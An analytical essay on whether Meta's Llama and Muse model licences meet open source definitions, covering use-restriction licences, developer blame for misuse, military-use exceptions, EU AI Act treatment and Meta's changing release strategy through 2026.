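In 2025, the Open Source Initiative repeated its verdict for the Llama 3 models in *Meta’s LLaMa license is still not Open Source*. It agreed with the Free Software Foundation that the Llama 3.1 licence restricts what people can use the model for, and said that the licence still breaks points 5 and 6. It also complained that newer licences exclude, without explanation, "any persons in the European Union". This overstates the exclusion, which covers only multimodal models and does not affect people who use finished products. But an open source licence could not contain even this narrower clause, because it gives developers in California a right that it denies to developers in Germany.

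The OSI stressed that this verdict does not depend on its newer definition, the OSAID. The main dispute over the OSAID is about training data, and someone who thinks the OSI asks for too little information about data, or too much, can still agree that Llama's licence is not an open source licence. Meta could object that the older definition was written for programs, and the OSI itself was unsure in 2023 whether the term could apply to a language model at all. But points 5 and 6 make as much sense for a model as for a program, because they concern who may use something and for what.

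Llama would also fail the newer definition. Llama 2 failed the volunteers' test in 2024, and Meta has since disclosed little about its data. The *Meta Transparency Report*, part of an index by Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, quotes Meta as saying that it uses publicly available data, licensed data and information from its own products, including public Instagram and Facebook posts and people's conversations with its assistant. A skilled person could not build an equivalent system from that description.

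### Meta's reply

Meta's main answer is that nobody has settled what open source AI means. When the OSI published the OSAID in October 2024, Meta told The Verge that there was no single definition of open source AI and that earlier definitions of open source did not capture the complexity of modern models. It had already objected to drafts of the OSAID that August. According to The Economist's *Mark Zuckerberg and Meta’s beef with the open-source AI community*, Meta disliked the OSI's binary approach and appeared to think a spectrum of openness better suited models that cost so much to develop. Meta also argued that only a few models met the OSI's definition, none of them state of the art.

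Meta is right that people disagree about what counts as open source AI, but the Free Software Foundation, the OSI and Mozilla disagree mainly about training data and whether to have a threshold. None of them proposes letting a developer call a model open source while barring its largest competitors from using it. Some groups, such as Open Future, support allowing bans on harmful uses, but that would not justify Meta's user limit or its EU exclusion.

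The argument that openness is a spectrum doesn't help Meta much either. If openness comes in degrees, Llama is most naturally described as more open than ChatGPT and less open than Olmo, whereas calling it "open source" without qualification places it at the most open end. No leading model met the OSI's standard in 2024, which is a fair criticism of the standard's usefulness but no reason to think that Llama met it.

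A better defence would be that words mean what people use them to mean. Many developers and journalists call any downloadable model open source, and Meta's usage may become correct if enough of them continue. But the term still has its older meaning for the programmers and lawyers who rely on it when they choose software, and they are the people most likely to build on Llama.

### The two Muse licences

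Meta's first Muse model, released in April 2026, was closed. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) reported that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, nevertheless promised "new open source models" in the family. Later that year, Meta published the weights of two models under very different terms.

Meta released Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion parameters, in August under Apache 2.0. The OSI has approved that licence, which contains no user limit, list of forbidden uses or European exclusion. In *Meta’s Bold Open-Weight Bet Is Meant to Muse Developers*, Saini (2026) quotes Amanda Brock, the head of OpenUK, calling it "a true open source licence without any commercial restrictions". Brock added that the model is not fully open source, because Meta released the weights without the training data, code and other components.

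The change affects how modified models can be named. On Hugging Face, arpecious offers a model called Optime 30B with Muse Glimmer's documentation attached. Under the licences for Llama 3.1 and later, a modified version would have needed a name beginning with "Llama".

Muse Glimmer is a much harder case than Llama. Its licence meets the older definition, but the OSAID also requires a model to come with its training code and a detailed account of its training data, and Muse Glimmer doesn't meet that requirement. Meta could still reasonably argue that the model is open source, on the grounds that people modify models by fine-tuning their weights, which makes weights the proper equivalent of source code. It never had a reasonable argument for calling Llama open source.

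Muse Spark Open, the much larger model that Meta released in October, has a restrictive licence again. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says that the new Muse Model License has "limited commercial terms" that let many developers use the model for free. Riley (2026) reports in *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work* that developers pay nothing to adapt the model or include it in their own software, but a company that sells it as a hosted service needs a separate agreement with Meta once its gross revenue passes $20 million over twelve months. Riley adds that products built on the model must carry a "Built with Muse Spark Open" label, and that nobody may use it for military purposes or critical infrastructure.

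The hosting clause doesn't cover a company that runs the model only inside its own products, however large the company is, whereas Llama's user limit did. But the clause can apply to much smaller companies, because a fairly modest cloud business can have $20 million in revenue, while hardly any company has 700 million users. It could also raise prices for users. Few can run a model with 816 billion parameters themselves, so most will use a hosting platform, and a host that has to pay Meta may pass on the cost. Meta announced seven such platforms at launch, including Together AI and OpenRouter.

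The Muse Model License fails the Open Source Definition for much the same reasons as Llama's licences. Its ban on military and infrastructure uses breaks point 6, and a condition that applies only to hosting companies above a certain size is hard to reconcile with point 5. However, Meta's announcement calls the model "open-weight" throughout and does not call it open source. That description is accurate and close to what the OSI had been asking for since 2023.

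### Open-washing as an ethical charge

Accusing Meta of open-washing implies that Llama does not meet a definition of open source, and also that calling it open source misled people and left them worse off.

Developers seem the most likely to have been misled, even though, as Meta could point out, it published the licences and nobody can download Llama without agreeing to one. A label like "open source" is meant to save people from studying each licence. A programmer who picks an open source database doesn't need to check whether her employer's size, nationality or industry affects her right to use it. If she assumes the same about Llama, she may build a product for an electricity grid, or a European company may build one around Llama 4, before learning that the licence doesn't allow it. Mark Surman of Mozilla told The Economist that a watertight definition would free developers from being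 "at the whim" of Zuckerberg's goodwill.

The wider public may also be misled about how much outsiders can check. In 2024 Andreas Liesenfeld and Mark Dingemanse, of Radboud University in the Netherlands, compared more than 45 generative AI systems on fourteen aspects of openness, from training data to licences and documentation. They found that many systems whose developers called them open source were open-weight at best, and that many companies withheld information about their data to avoid scrutiny. More recently, the OSAI Index, a European database that assesses models component by component, found an adequate model card for Llama 4, but no data sheet and no scientific paper. It also records that the OSI does not recognise the model's licence. Some people may trust Llama because they think independent experts can inspect how Meta made it, but nobody outside Meta can do so.

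Calling Meta's models open source also harms developers who release everything. The Allen Institute for AI publishes Olmo's data and training code, which takes work, helps competitors and exposes the institute to criticism. It gets less credit for this if Meta can use the same label while releasing much less. If developers get the same credit whether or not they publish their data, fewer will publish it. This is probably the label's most lasting harm, because it doesn't depend on anyone misreading a licence. Ali Farhadi, who led the institute in 2024, said of the Llama models, "We love them, we celebrate them, we cherish them", but added that they were not open source.

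It is less clear how much of this is Meta's fault. The press also used the term loosely, and still does. Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model* reported in August 2026 that Muse Spark 1.2 would "go open source", though the version Meta eventually released has a licence that open source developers would not recognise as open source. It is also hard to establish whether Meta meant to deceive anyone, but it knew about the OSI's objection from 2023 and kept using the term while its own lawyers wrote "proprietary" in the licences. The charge of open-washing seems fair for Llama but unfair for Muse Spark Open, because Meta's announcement describes that model correctly, even though its restrictions are comparable.

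### What the label is worth in law

A company might also want the label because some laws are more lenient towards open source developers. Stefano Maffulli, then head of the OSI, told The Economist in 2024 that Meta might be "abusing" the term for this reason. The main such law is the European Union's AI Act. Kai Zenner, a European Parliament adviser who worked on the Act, noted that it made exceptions for open source models but gave conflicting definitions of them. In California, Mozilla, Hugging Face and EleutherAI urged the sponsor of an AI safety bill, SB 1047, to agree on a precise definition with the OSI. The governor vetoed the bill in September 2024.

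Article 53 of the AI Act sets four main duties for companies that supply general-purpose models. They must keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to businesses that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of open source models are exempt from only the first two. To qualify, a developer must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, under a licence that lets people use, modify and distribute the model. This test is easier to pass than the OSAID's because it does not require the training code or as detailed an account of the data.

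The exemption does not cover models that the Act classes as carrying systemic risk, and a frontier release is likely to be one of these (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*). The Act presumes systemic risk if training a model took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Meta reported using nearly four times that many for the largest version of Llama 3.1, so calling it open source could not have earned Meta this exemption.

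In July 2025 the European Commission said in guidelines that a licence does not count as open source under the Act if it restricts use above a certain number of users or requires a separate commercial licence for particular uses. The user limit therefore appears to disqualify every Llama model, including the smaller ones, and the hosting clause appears to disqualify Muse Spark Open. Of these models, Muse Glimmer has the best claim to count as open source because it has an Apache licence.

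So the "open source" label isn't worth much to Meta under the Commission's current reading of the Act. This weakens Maffulli's suspicion, but only in hindsight. In August 2024 the Commission had not yet said what it would accept, and a company with a popular model and a loose definition of open source had some reason to hope that its definition would prevail.

### Whether developers care

Many developers would not care whether Meta's models count as open source. They want to know how good a model is and whether they can get it, and most will never run into the restrictions. For example, a ten-person company making a tool for accountants would not be affected by the limits on companies with more than 700 million users or on running power stations. The Economist reported that people had downloaded Llama models more than 300 million times by August 2024, which suggests that the licences put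 off few developers.

Reactions to Muse Spark Open fit this view. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, called it by far the strongest American open model and estimated that the week's releases had roughly halved the gap between the best American and Chinese open models. Access has also improved for those who can afford the hardware. Meta ran the model on two Apple desktop computers with about a terabyte of memory between them, so a small firm with similar equipment could use it without sending its data to anyone else.

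This is a good reason to be glad that Meta publishes weights, as the OSI said about Llama 2, but it is a weaker defence of calling the models open source. If developers don't care about the words "open source", Meta gives up very little by not using them, and it announced Muse Spark Open without them. Developers also don't always know at the start which licence terms will matter to them. A small hosting company can grow past $20 million in revenue, and the maker of a route-planning tool may find that its best prospective customer is an army.

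## Freedom to use a model for any purpose, and limits on harmful use

The multilingual model BLOOM would probably meet the OSI's definition if its licence let people use it for any purpose. The researchers who built it chose instead to give the model away but forbid uses they considered harmful, and the Open Source Definition does not allow such restrictions. People who favour publishing models therefore disagree about whether a developer who gives a model to everyone should also limit how people use it.

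### The case for unrestricted use

The OSI wants people to be able to use a technology without asking permission. A use restriction hinders even people its author did not mean to stop, because someone has to interpret it. If a licence forbids medical advice, a clinic that wants to use a model to explain blood test results to patients needs a lawyer's opinion or the developer's consent. The developer may take months to answer, or may no longer exist.

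People also disagree about what is harmful. A pacifist would forbid all work for armies, while many others think helping to defend their country is a duty. If developers write their own views into licences, users have to follow the views of whoever made the best model.

Restrictions on use also accumulate when programs are combined. Richard Stallman argued in a 2012 essay, *Why Programs Must Not Limit the Freedom to Run Them*, that users of an operating system would have to obey the conditions set by every author whose program it includes. AI developers face a similar problem when they merge several models or train one model on the outputs of others.

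Finally, the Open Source Initiative (OSI) regards harm as a matter for the law. It explains in its FAQ that its AI definition has no safety limits because responsible use, including "appropriate government regulation", is a separate conversation. A law binds everyone, including people who never accepted a licence, and legislatures can revise it. Developers can also act responsibly under the definition by testing a model, training it to refuse dangerous requests, or keeping it private, since the definition does not require anyone to publish anything.

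The argument for leaving harmful use to the law is weakest where the law is missing or unjust. The OSI objected to Llama's requirement to obey the law partly because some laws are unjust. But if a government uses a model to identify members of a persecuted minority, and its own laws permit this, relying on the law does not protect the victims. Use restrictions seem most attractive in cases like this.

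### Responsible AI Licences

A Responsible AI Licence, or RAIL, lets people use, modify and share a model but lists things they may not do with it. *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (2020), by Danish Contractor and colleagues, argued for such licences. Existing ethical guidelines for AI had no legal force. A licence does, so a developer could turn a principle such as non-discrimination into a clause and take violators to court. The paper presents licences as a complement to legislation, not a substitute. It also argues that other people with a stake in a system, such as those who create its data, should have a say in how others may use it.

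BigScience (2022), the group behind BLOOM, wrote a licence for the model that forbids certain uses, and that August adapted it into a general licence called Open RAIL-M. The forbidden uses include exploiting minors, spreading false information in order to harm people, making fully automated decisions that damage someone's legal rights, giving medical advice, and generating information for law enforcement or asylum cases. Anyone who passes on the model or a modified version must impose the same restrictions, much as copyleft requires people to pass on the same freedoms.

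Whoever drafts a licence's list of banned uses has to guess which uses will do more harm than good, and the guess stays in the licence as the technology improves. Asylum seekers have good reason not to want a 2022 language model used in their cases, and few laws at the time dealt with language models, so a ban in the licence could protect them. But a ban on medical advice also applies to a charity that runs a health line in a region with hardly any doctors.

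These licences have spread. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses* (2024) found a growing trend towards them across more than 170,000 model repositories. By the end of 2023, about 40,000 software and model repositories used one. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (2025) also found increasing adoption among 1.7 million models on Hugging Face. It analysed more than 300 licences made with a licence generator and found that people tended to choose similar combinations of clauses. That is encouraging for those who want standard terms. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses* argues for such terms because many slightly different lists confuse users, but accepts that some fields, such as medicine, need clauses of their own.

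Repository counts probably overstate how many developers chose these licences freely, because a modified model has to keep the original's restrictions and a popular model can have thousands of modified versions. Many of the most-used models have OSI-approved licences, which cannot restrict what a model is used for. The Chinese developer DeepSeek restricted the uses of its V3 model in December 2024, but a month later released R1 under the MIT licence, which has no such limits.

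Other developers have given advice instead of rules. Kevin Klyman's review of acceptable use policies, which Stanford CRFM (2024) published, lists several models released without a policy, many of them under permissive licences. The developer of one of these models advised in its documentation against using it to interact with humans without further guardrails and the users' consent. A conscientious company would take that advice seriously and could understand it without a lawyer.

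### Is the releaser to blame for misuse?

Whether developers should restrict the use of their models depends partly on whether they are to blame when a stranger misuses what they published. On one long-standing view, they mostly are not. H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré observed in *Causation in the Law* (1959) that when one person freely and knowingly exploits a situation another created, we normally treat the harm as the exploiter's doing. On this view, if a fraudster uses Llama to write scam emails, the fraudster, not Meta, caused the victims' losses.

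Exceptions apply to people who had a duty to guard against the wrongdoer. In a 1948 English case, a decorator went out for wallpaper and left his client's house unlocked, and the court made him pay for the jewellery that a thief took. The thief acted freely, but the decorator's duty to his client included keeping thieves out. The dispute about AI is largely over whether developers owe the public similar care.

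Philosophers who write about complicity, or contributing to someone else's wrong, often treat it as a matter of degree. Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin, in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), consider how bad the wrong is, how much the contribution mattered, what the contributor knew or should have known, and whether the contributor shared the wrongdoer's purpose. A developer that publishes a general-purpose model doesn't share fraudsters' purposes or know of any particular fraud, but it does know that some users will commit fraud. If the model helps them only a little, the developer deserves little blame. But if the developer has evidence that its model could help someone build a biological weapon, it can't excuse itself by saying it doesn't know who would try.

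Biologists have argued about a similar problem for longer. In 2001, Australian researchers looking for a way to control mice reported that they had accidentally made an unusually lethal mousepox virus. Critics asked whether they should have published the method, since it might also work on smallpox. Seumas Miller and Michael Selgelid discussed the case in a 2007 article on the "dual-use dilemma". They treated it as a real dilemma because the researcher intends only to do good but gives others the means to do harm.

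Published weights, like that paper, can reach anyone, and the developer can't take them back. But a model is more like a tool, because it can do some of the skilled work for its user, whereas a reader of the paper still needs a laboratory and years of training. Few people would blame a shop for selling a kitchen knife to a murderer unless he had told the staff what he planned to do. A developer that publishes weights never meets its users, so it never hears their plans. This is a weaker excuse than it seems, because the developer chose to distribute the model in a way that prevents it from finding out.

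A company that runs a model as a service can find out when customers use it for harm, and under OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) people who break the rules may lose access. If such a company notices that a customer is planning a crime and keeps serving him, it is more to blame than someone who published weights and never knew about the plan. A service provider's responsibility therefore continues while the service runs. A developer that publishes weights has to take nearly all its precautions before release, by testing the model, training it to refuse dangerous requests, and deciding whether to publish it.

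Developers can reply that somebody else would have released a similar model anyway. If that is true, their release contributed less to the harm, but every competing developer can make the same argument about the others. A developer that takes credit for what strangers discover with its model also cannot easily disclaim responsibility for their other uses of it.

Whoever releases a model seems to share responsibility for severe misuse that they could have foreseen, and to bear much less for ordinary misuse. But they can't meet that responsibility by adding a clause to the licence, because the people most likely to do severe harm are the least likely to obey it.

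### What a licence can enforce

To enforce a use restriction, a developer has to learn about the forbidden use, identify the user, and persuade a court that the terms bind that person. Each step is difficult when people run the model on their own computers. Meta confirms that it cannot see the inputs or outputs of a downloaded Llama model, so it can't check whether users obey its policy. Open RAIL-M reserves the developer's right to restrict a violator's use remotely, but this can't be done if the model is on an offline computer. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* calls for tools to track compliance, which suggests that nobody had a good idea of how many people were obeying these licences, even years after they appeared.

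The terms may not bind everyone, either. Under Meta's *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy*, anyone who accesses or uses the model agrees to the rules. If copyright covers model weights, which is still unsettled, Meta could act against anyone who copies them in breach of the licence. If it doesn't, Meta would have to rely mainly on contract law. A contract normally binds only the people who agreed to it, and someone who got the weights from a friend could claim never to have agreed.

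Lambert calls the licence for Muse Spark Open unproven in court, and expects that many people will ignore it and that Meta will pursue only egregious violations. Lambert also says almost no one complies with rules like Llama's requirement to label products "Built with Llama", although adding the label is almost no burden. People may take a ban on weapons work more seriously than a label. But a missing label is visible to anyone, and Meta will find it much harder to police rules that people can break in private.

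Restrictions probably affect organisations with lawyers most. A bank would hesitate to build a product in breach of a licence, since a customer, an investor or a disgruntled employee might find out. A developer can also threaten to withdraw a hosting company's licence, which gives the developer some influence over the host's customers. A restriction gives the developer a basis for publicly condemning a use. *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* argues that licences can also help create and spread norms of responsible behaviour.

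The effect on liability is less certain. If a victim sues, the developer can point out that it forbade the use, which may help its defence. The restriction helps the victim less, because someone who isn't a party to a licence usually can't enforce it.

### Meta and military use of Llama

Llama's acceptable use policy forbids military work and espionage. In early November 2024, Reuters reported that Chinese military researchers had used a Llama model to build a chatbot. According to GZERO Media's *Meta’s AI is being used by Chinese military researchers*, they expected it to help with intelligence analysis, strategic planning, simulation training and command decisions. Meta said that this broke its terms and that it had taken action against the developers, but did not specify the action. It also argued that one outdated American model was irrelevant when China was investing more than a trillion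 dollars in AI.

Three days after the report, Meta announced that it would make Llama available to US defence and national security agencies and their contractors. AIhub's *Meta now allows military agencies to access its AI software* (2024) noted that the exception reportedly also covered similar agencies in the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. In September 2025 Meta added France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, NATO and the institutions of the European Union. The ban on military use is still in the policy for Llama 4, so every other army needs Meta's permission.

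Until the announcement, the ban had restrained the wrong people from Washington's point of view. American contractors, who tend to obey licences, couldn't use Llama for defence work without Meta's consent, while the Chinese researchers used it anyway. Gizmodo's *Meta Wants You to Know It Really Loves America* said that anyone who got hold of Llama could do essentially whatever they wanted with it. The licence didn't allow this, but the Chinese researchers had just shown that the claim was close to true in practice.

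Whether Meta was right to make the exception depends on the reason for the ban. If language models are too unreliable for decisions about killing, the exception is hard to defend, because the model makes the same mistakes for an American commander as for a Chinese one. If the purpose is to keep Llama away from governments that might use it unjustly, it makes sense to choose among governments, but then a company is deciding which armies deserve help. The OSI could fairly say that users don't depend on a developer's judgement in this way under an open source licence. Supporters of restrictions could reply that any army in the world could have used Llama under such a licence.

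AIhub also objected that people who use Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger may be helping military programmes without realising it, because some versions of these apps use Llama and their users' public posts help to train it. By Lepora and Goodin's criteria, someone who posts holiday photographs is barely complicit, because she doesn't know about the military use and her contribution to it is tiny. She has a stronger complaint that Meta never asked her permission to use her posts in this way.

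Meta's two open-weight Muse models now have opposite rules on military use. Muse Glimmer's Apache licence lets any army use it, whereas the policy for Muse Spark Open reportedly forbids military use, and Meta mentioned no exception for US agencies when it announced the model. According to Lambert, the policy also covers the model's outputs and models derived from it, so a developer who trains on its text may have to observe the ban too. Meta also gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training before publishing it. Treating a more capable model more strictly is generally reasonable, but here it does little to keep Meta's technology out of military hands. The Llama model that the Chinese researchers adapted had 13 billion parameters, fewer than half as many as Muse Glimmer.

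## Meta's stated reasons for openness and its record

In February 2023, Meta offered its first Llama model only to approved researchers, but someone leaked the weights within about a week. That July, it let nearly anyone download Llama 2. Mark Zuckerberg explained this policy in a letter titled *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, published on July 23, 2024, alongside Llama 3.1. The largest version of Llama 3.1 was Meta's best model at the time and came close to the best closed models. Meta now sells access to its best models and publishes weaker ones, so some of the letter's reasons may no longer hold.

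### The letter of July 2024

Zuckerberg began with Unix, an operating system that large technology companies once sold in competing closed versions. Linux started as a cheap alternative that programmers could modify, and eventually overtook the closed versions because so many people worked on it. Zuckerberg expected AI to develop the same way. He used "open source" loosely to mean models that people could download under the Llama licence, and argued that such models were good for developers, Meta and the world.

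Zuckerberg wrote that developers want to train models on their own data, run them without sending sensitive information to anyone, and avoid depending on a supplier that can change a model, its price or its terms. By Meta's estimate, running the largest Llama 3.1 model cost about half as much as using OpenAI's GPT-4o. These advantages are real, but any good model with available weights provides them, including those Chinese developers now offer. Zuckerberg also told developers that Llama would last as a platform, but that depended on what Meta did later.

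Zuckerberg was unusually frank about what Meta hoped to gain. His main concern was that a rival might control technology Meta needed. Meta had spent years building phone apps under Apple's rules, and he complained that Apple taxed developers and blocked features Meta wanted to offer. He thought owning a model would not be enough to avoid the same dependence in AI, because if only Meta used Llama, nobody else would build tools for it or adapt chips to run it. Llama would then fall behind, as the closed versions of Unix had.

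Meta's models were expensive to build, but Zuckerberg argued that competition in AI was so intense that publishing any one model gave away little advantage. He added that Meta did not make its money by selling access to models, so a free release did not undercut its revenue as it would for a company like OpenAI. Meta had also saved billions of dollars by publishing its data centre designs, because suppliers had adopted them as a standard. Siegler, a technology writer, thought the argument about competition was good for the moment but expected the race to slow eventually.

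Meta argued on moral grounds that open models would spread the benefits of AI to more people, keep power from concentrating in a few companies, and make AI safer because more people could examine it. Zuckerberg called open source "necessary for a positive AI future".

The moral reasons, if they are sound, apply equally to every AI developer, including those that sell subscriptions, such as OpenAI. The business reasons apply only to a company in Meta's position in 2024, with no AI service to sell and a strong fear of depending on somebody else's. If Meta began to sell access to its models, much of its business case for openness would disappear.

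### The retreat

Llama 4, released in April 2025, disappointed many developers. Meta published two versions and held back a larger one, Behemoth, which it was still training. Zuckerberg then reorganised the company's AI work into a new group, Meta Superintelligence Labs, and hired Alexandr Wang, the head of the data company Scale AI, to lead it.

On July 30, 2025, Zuckerberg published a second Meta letter, *Personal Superintelligence*. He wanted everyone to have a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, working for their own goals. He wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful about what we choose to open-source’*, took this as a sign that Meta might be preparing to scale back its openness.

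Zuckerberg told investors the same day that his thinking had not changed much, since Meta had never published everything it made. He cited the safety of systems approaching superintelligence as one reason for holding models back. He also said that some models had become too large for most people to run, so publishing them might mainly help Meta's competitors. This second reason is commercial and does not appear in his public letter. It is also in tension with his 2024 claim that publishing a model gives away little.

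Meta released Muse Spark on April 8, 2026, but kept its weights private. Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) called this a pivot from the company's earlier strategy. According to Quartz (2026), Meta was considering offering the model to selected partners through an API and hoped to make later versions open. In *Life After Llama*, the education company DeepLearning.AI thought Meta was positioning itself to compete with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for business customers. It described the change as a significant loss for developers, many of whom had built projects on Llama.

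Safety may have contributed to this decision but was probably not the main reason. Quartz also reported that an unnamed Meta executive conceded that Muse Spark trailed rival models in some respects. A weaker model can still be dangerous to publish, but Muse Spark was far from the superintelligence Zuckerberg worried about in his 2025 letter. He later wrote that Meta would "resume" open releases now that its new lab was operating, which suggests the pause had at least as much to do with rebuilding the lab as with danger.

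### The essay of August 2026

Zuckerberg returned to the subject in *The AI Future Is for Everyone*, an opinion article published in *The Wall Street Journal* on July 28, 2026 (Zuckerberg, 2026). On August 10, he published Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay of more than 6,000 words. The essay's central claim is that superintelligence will be safe only if so many people have it that they keep one another in check.

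In the essay, Zuckerberg promised only that "we will resume releasing some open source models soon". He called open source a positive and important force, opposed restrictions on it, and presented American open models as a way to compete with China. Meta released Muse Glimmer the same day. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot of its struggling AI strategy* (2026) reported that Meta also promised to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 within a few weeks. That promise was more substantial than the one in the essay, since Muse Spark 1.2 was, according to Fortune (2026), the most advanced model Meta had on the market.

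Zuckerberg also wrote that neither he nor anyone else should decide alone how to deploy superintelligence. He therefore pledged that Meta would give its independent directors the power to approve the safety criteria for releasing models and to review whether each release met them. He encouraged other AI companies to do the same and suggested a similar process for the whole industry.

This would improve on the arrangements Meta described in April, under which the Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk could approve a model for deployment, while the board oversaw the company's compliance in general. Wang, the Chief AI Officer, also leads the group that builds the models, so he has an interest in releasing them. A director who isn't responsible for product launches is better placed to refuse.

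The essay gives the board power to approve the criteria and review each release, but it does not say that the board can stop a release that fails to meet them, which weakens the pledge. Zuckerberg also controls a majority of Meta's shareholder votes, so he could vote out directors who opposed him. He acknowledged that Meta is founder-controlled, but said that the chief executives of all the leading AI companies have extensive authority over releases. The comparison is fair, but it gives outsiders no more reason to trust Meta's board.

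### How people received the essay

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks from AI, rejected the essay's premise that people could control superintelligence. Its head, Anthony Aguirre, asked why Meta thought it or anyone else could control something so much more capable than people, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). He said Meta's path would end in "human replacement and disempowerment", and called on governments to pause advanced AI development in favour of tools that people can control.

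Aguirre's objection applies equally to closed models. If nobody can control a superintelligence, keeping its weights on a company's servers will not make it safe either. The objection does identify a weak part of Zuckerberg's essay, though. He argued that people will not adopt AI agents they don't trust, so if billions of people use and scrutinise them, Meta will have solved the problem of aligning them with their users. But people often trust products they can't evaluate. An agent could be popular because it is helpful every day and still behave badly in a rare situation its users have never seen.

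Journalists paid more attention to Meta's position in the market. Ars Technica called the announcements another reboot of a struggling strategy and saw the essay as an attempt to set Meta apart from OpenAI and Anthropic. Fortune read the essay's warning about a handful of companies controlling AI as an apparent jab at the same two rivals. Both are plausible accounts of why Meta published the essay in August, but they don't address whether it is right.

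### One model opened, a better one kept

Constantin reported that Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 on September 2 and would not say whether it would publish the weights. On October 12, Meta announced a stronger series in *Muse Wonder* (2026) and withheld those weights too. It published Muse Spark Open three days later, just over nine weeks after it had promised to publish Muse Spark 1.2 within a few weeks.

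Lambert thinks Muse Spark Open is most likely version 1.2 with extra safety training, which lowered its score by about one point on a broad index of tests. If so, Meta kept its promise, but by then the model was no longer Meta's best. Lambert placed Muse Spark Open behind the leading Chinese open-weight models, and Muse Wonder close to the best closed models from OpenAI and Google.

The table shows how this differs from Meta's earlier practice.

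| Date | Model | What Meta did with the weights | Meta's best finished model at the time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Llama 2 | Published them | Yes |
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 | Published them | Yes |
| April 2025 | Llama 4 | Published two versions | Yes, though Behemoth was in training |
| April 2026 | Muse Spark | Kept them | Yes |
| August 2026 | Muse Glimmer | Published them | No |
| September 2026 | Muse Spark 1.3 | Kept them | Yes |
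| October 12, 2026 | Muse Wonder | Kept them | Yes |
| October 15, 2026 | Muse Spark Open | Published them | No |

When Meta published Muse Spark Open, it said that it wanted "everyone to have access to the best models". It also mentioned the freedom to run advanced models at home and the benefits for safety research elsewhere. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports Wang as saying that Meta generally does not open its most advanced technology, for reasons of security and performance, but wants to keep offering good open models. "Performance" is ambiguous. Wang may have meant that the most capable models are the most dangerous to publish, or that Meta does not want to give its best work to competitors.

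Kitson contrasts this policy with Zuckerberg's recent suggestion on a podcast that it could be dangerous if Meta's competitors keep their most powerful models secret. The August essay said the most dangerous scenario would be one in which leading companies trained powerful models and kept them for themselves. Meta is only partly doing what Zuckerberg warned against. He was worried about companies that keep a powerful model for their own use, whereas Meta sells access to Muse Wonder, so its customers and competitors can use it, even though they can't download it.

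Still, far fewer people can use Muse Wonder than the essay's title suggests. At launch, Meta offered it through its API and coding product, and planned to bring it first to subscribers of its Muse assistant. Everyone else would have to wait for specialised models Meta intended to develop with it.

### The release thresholds

Meta published the rules behind these decisions, its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, on the day it released Muse Spark, according to *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). The framework covers three kinds of catastrophe: chemical and biological attacks, cyberattacks, and loss of control over AI. For each, Meta and outside experts describe scenarios that could lead to it. In one, a small group with little or moderate skill becomes able to carry out complex laboratory work. Meta then tests how much a model without safeguards would contribute to each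 scenario and assigns the model one of three risk levels.

- **Moderate or lower:** the model could not contribute substantially to any scenario. Meta may deploy it.
- **High:** deploying the model could contribute substantially to a scenario. Meta may deploy it only once tested safeguards have reduced the risk to moderate.
- **Critical:** merely continuing to develop the model could contribute substantially to a scenario, or deploying it would make a scenario possible in a way that Meta can't prevent. Meta may continue development only if the risk is acceptable, and may deploy the model only if safeguards reduce the risk to moderate.

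The framework counts only outcomes that people could not already achieve, at the same scale or cost, without general-purpose AI. Meta also considers how it plans to release a model. Since people who download a model can run it without the provider's filters, the same rules could allow a closed release of a model and forbid an open one.

The framework thus gives Meta a principled reason to close some models, but it doesn't show that Meta closed Muse Wonder for that reason. The most direct evidence would be the risk level Meta's testers would assign to Muse Wonder if its weights could be downloaded. If that level were moderate, the framework would allow Meta to publish the weights, and safety would not explain why Meta withheld them.

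Meta said that Muse Spark Open had met the thresholds for release under its "Superintelligence Scaling Framework", which appears from its name to be a successor to the April document. The announcement did not mention the board's review. Meta put detailed results in the model's documentation but said that the full evaluation report would come later. The delay matters because Meta can't recall the weights if outsiders find a serious mistake in the report.

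### Did the reasons change?

Meta's business case for openness changed a great deal. In 2024, Zuckerberg could say that selling access to models wasn't Meta's business. By October 2026, Meta was selling access through an API and subscriptions. In the Cheeky Pint podcast interview *Muse Wonder* (2026), Zuckerberg recalled committing something like $100 billion or $200 billion to Meta's new models before he had seen whether they worked. Spending on that scale gives the company a strong reason to charge for them.

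Zuckerberg also seems to have changed his mind about how much a company gives away when it publishes a model. In 2024 he thought it gave away little, because competitors were so close behind. In the August 2026 essay he still thought competitors copied each other within months, but concluded that "maintaining even a two-month advantage is incredibly valuable", because people always want the most advanced model. He was writing about America's lead over China, but the reasoning applies equally to Meta's lead over another company.

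Zuckerberg's fear of depending on a rival is now a weaker reason for openness too, since Meta has a leading model of its own whether or not it publishes the weights. His hope that outsiders will improve Meta's models is still a good reason to publish some of them. Apple, for example, helped get Muse Spark Open running on its desktop computers, which is the kind of contribution he had in mind.

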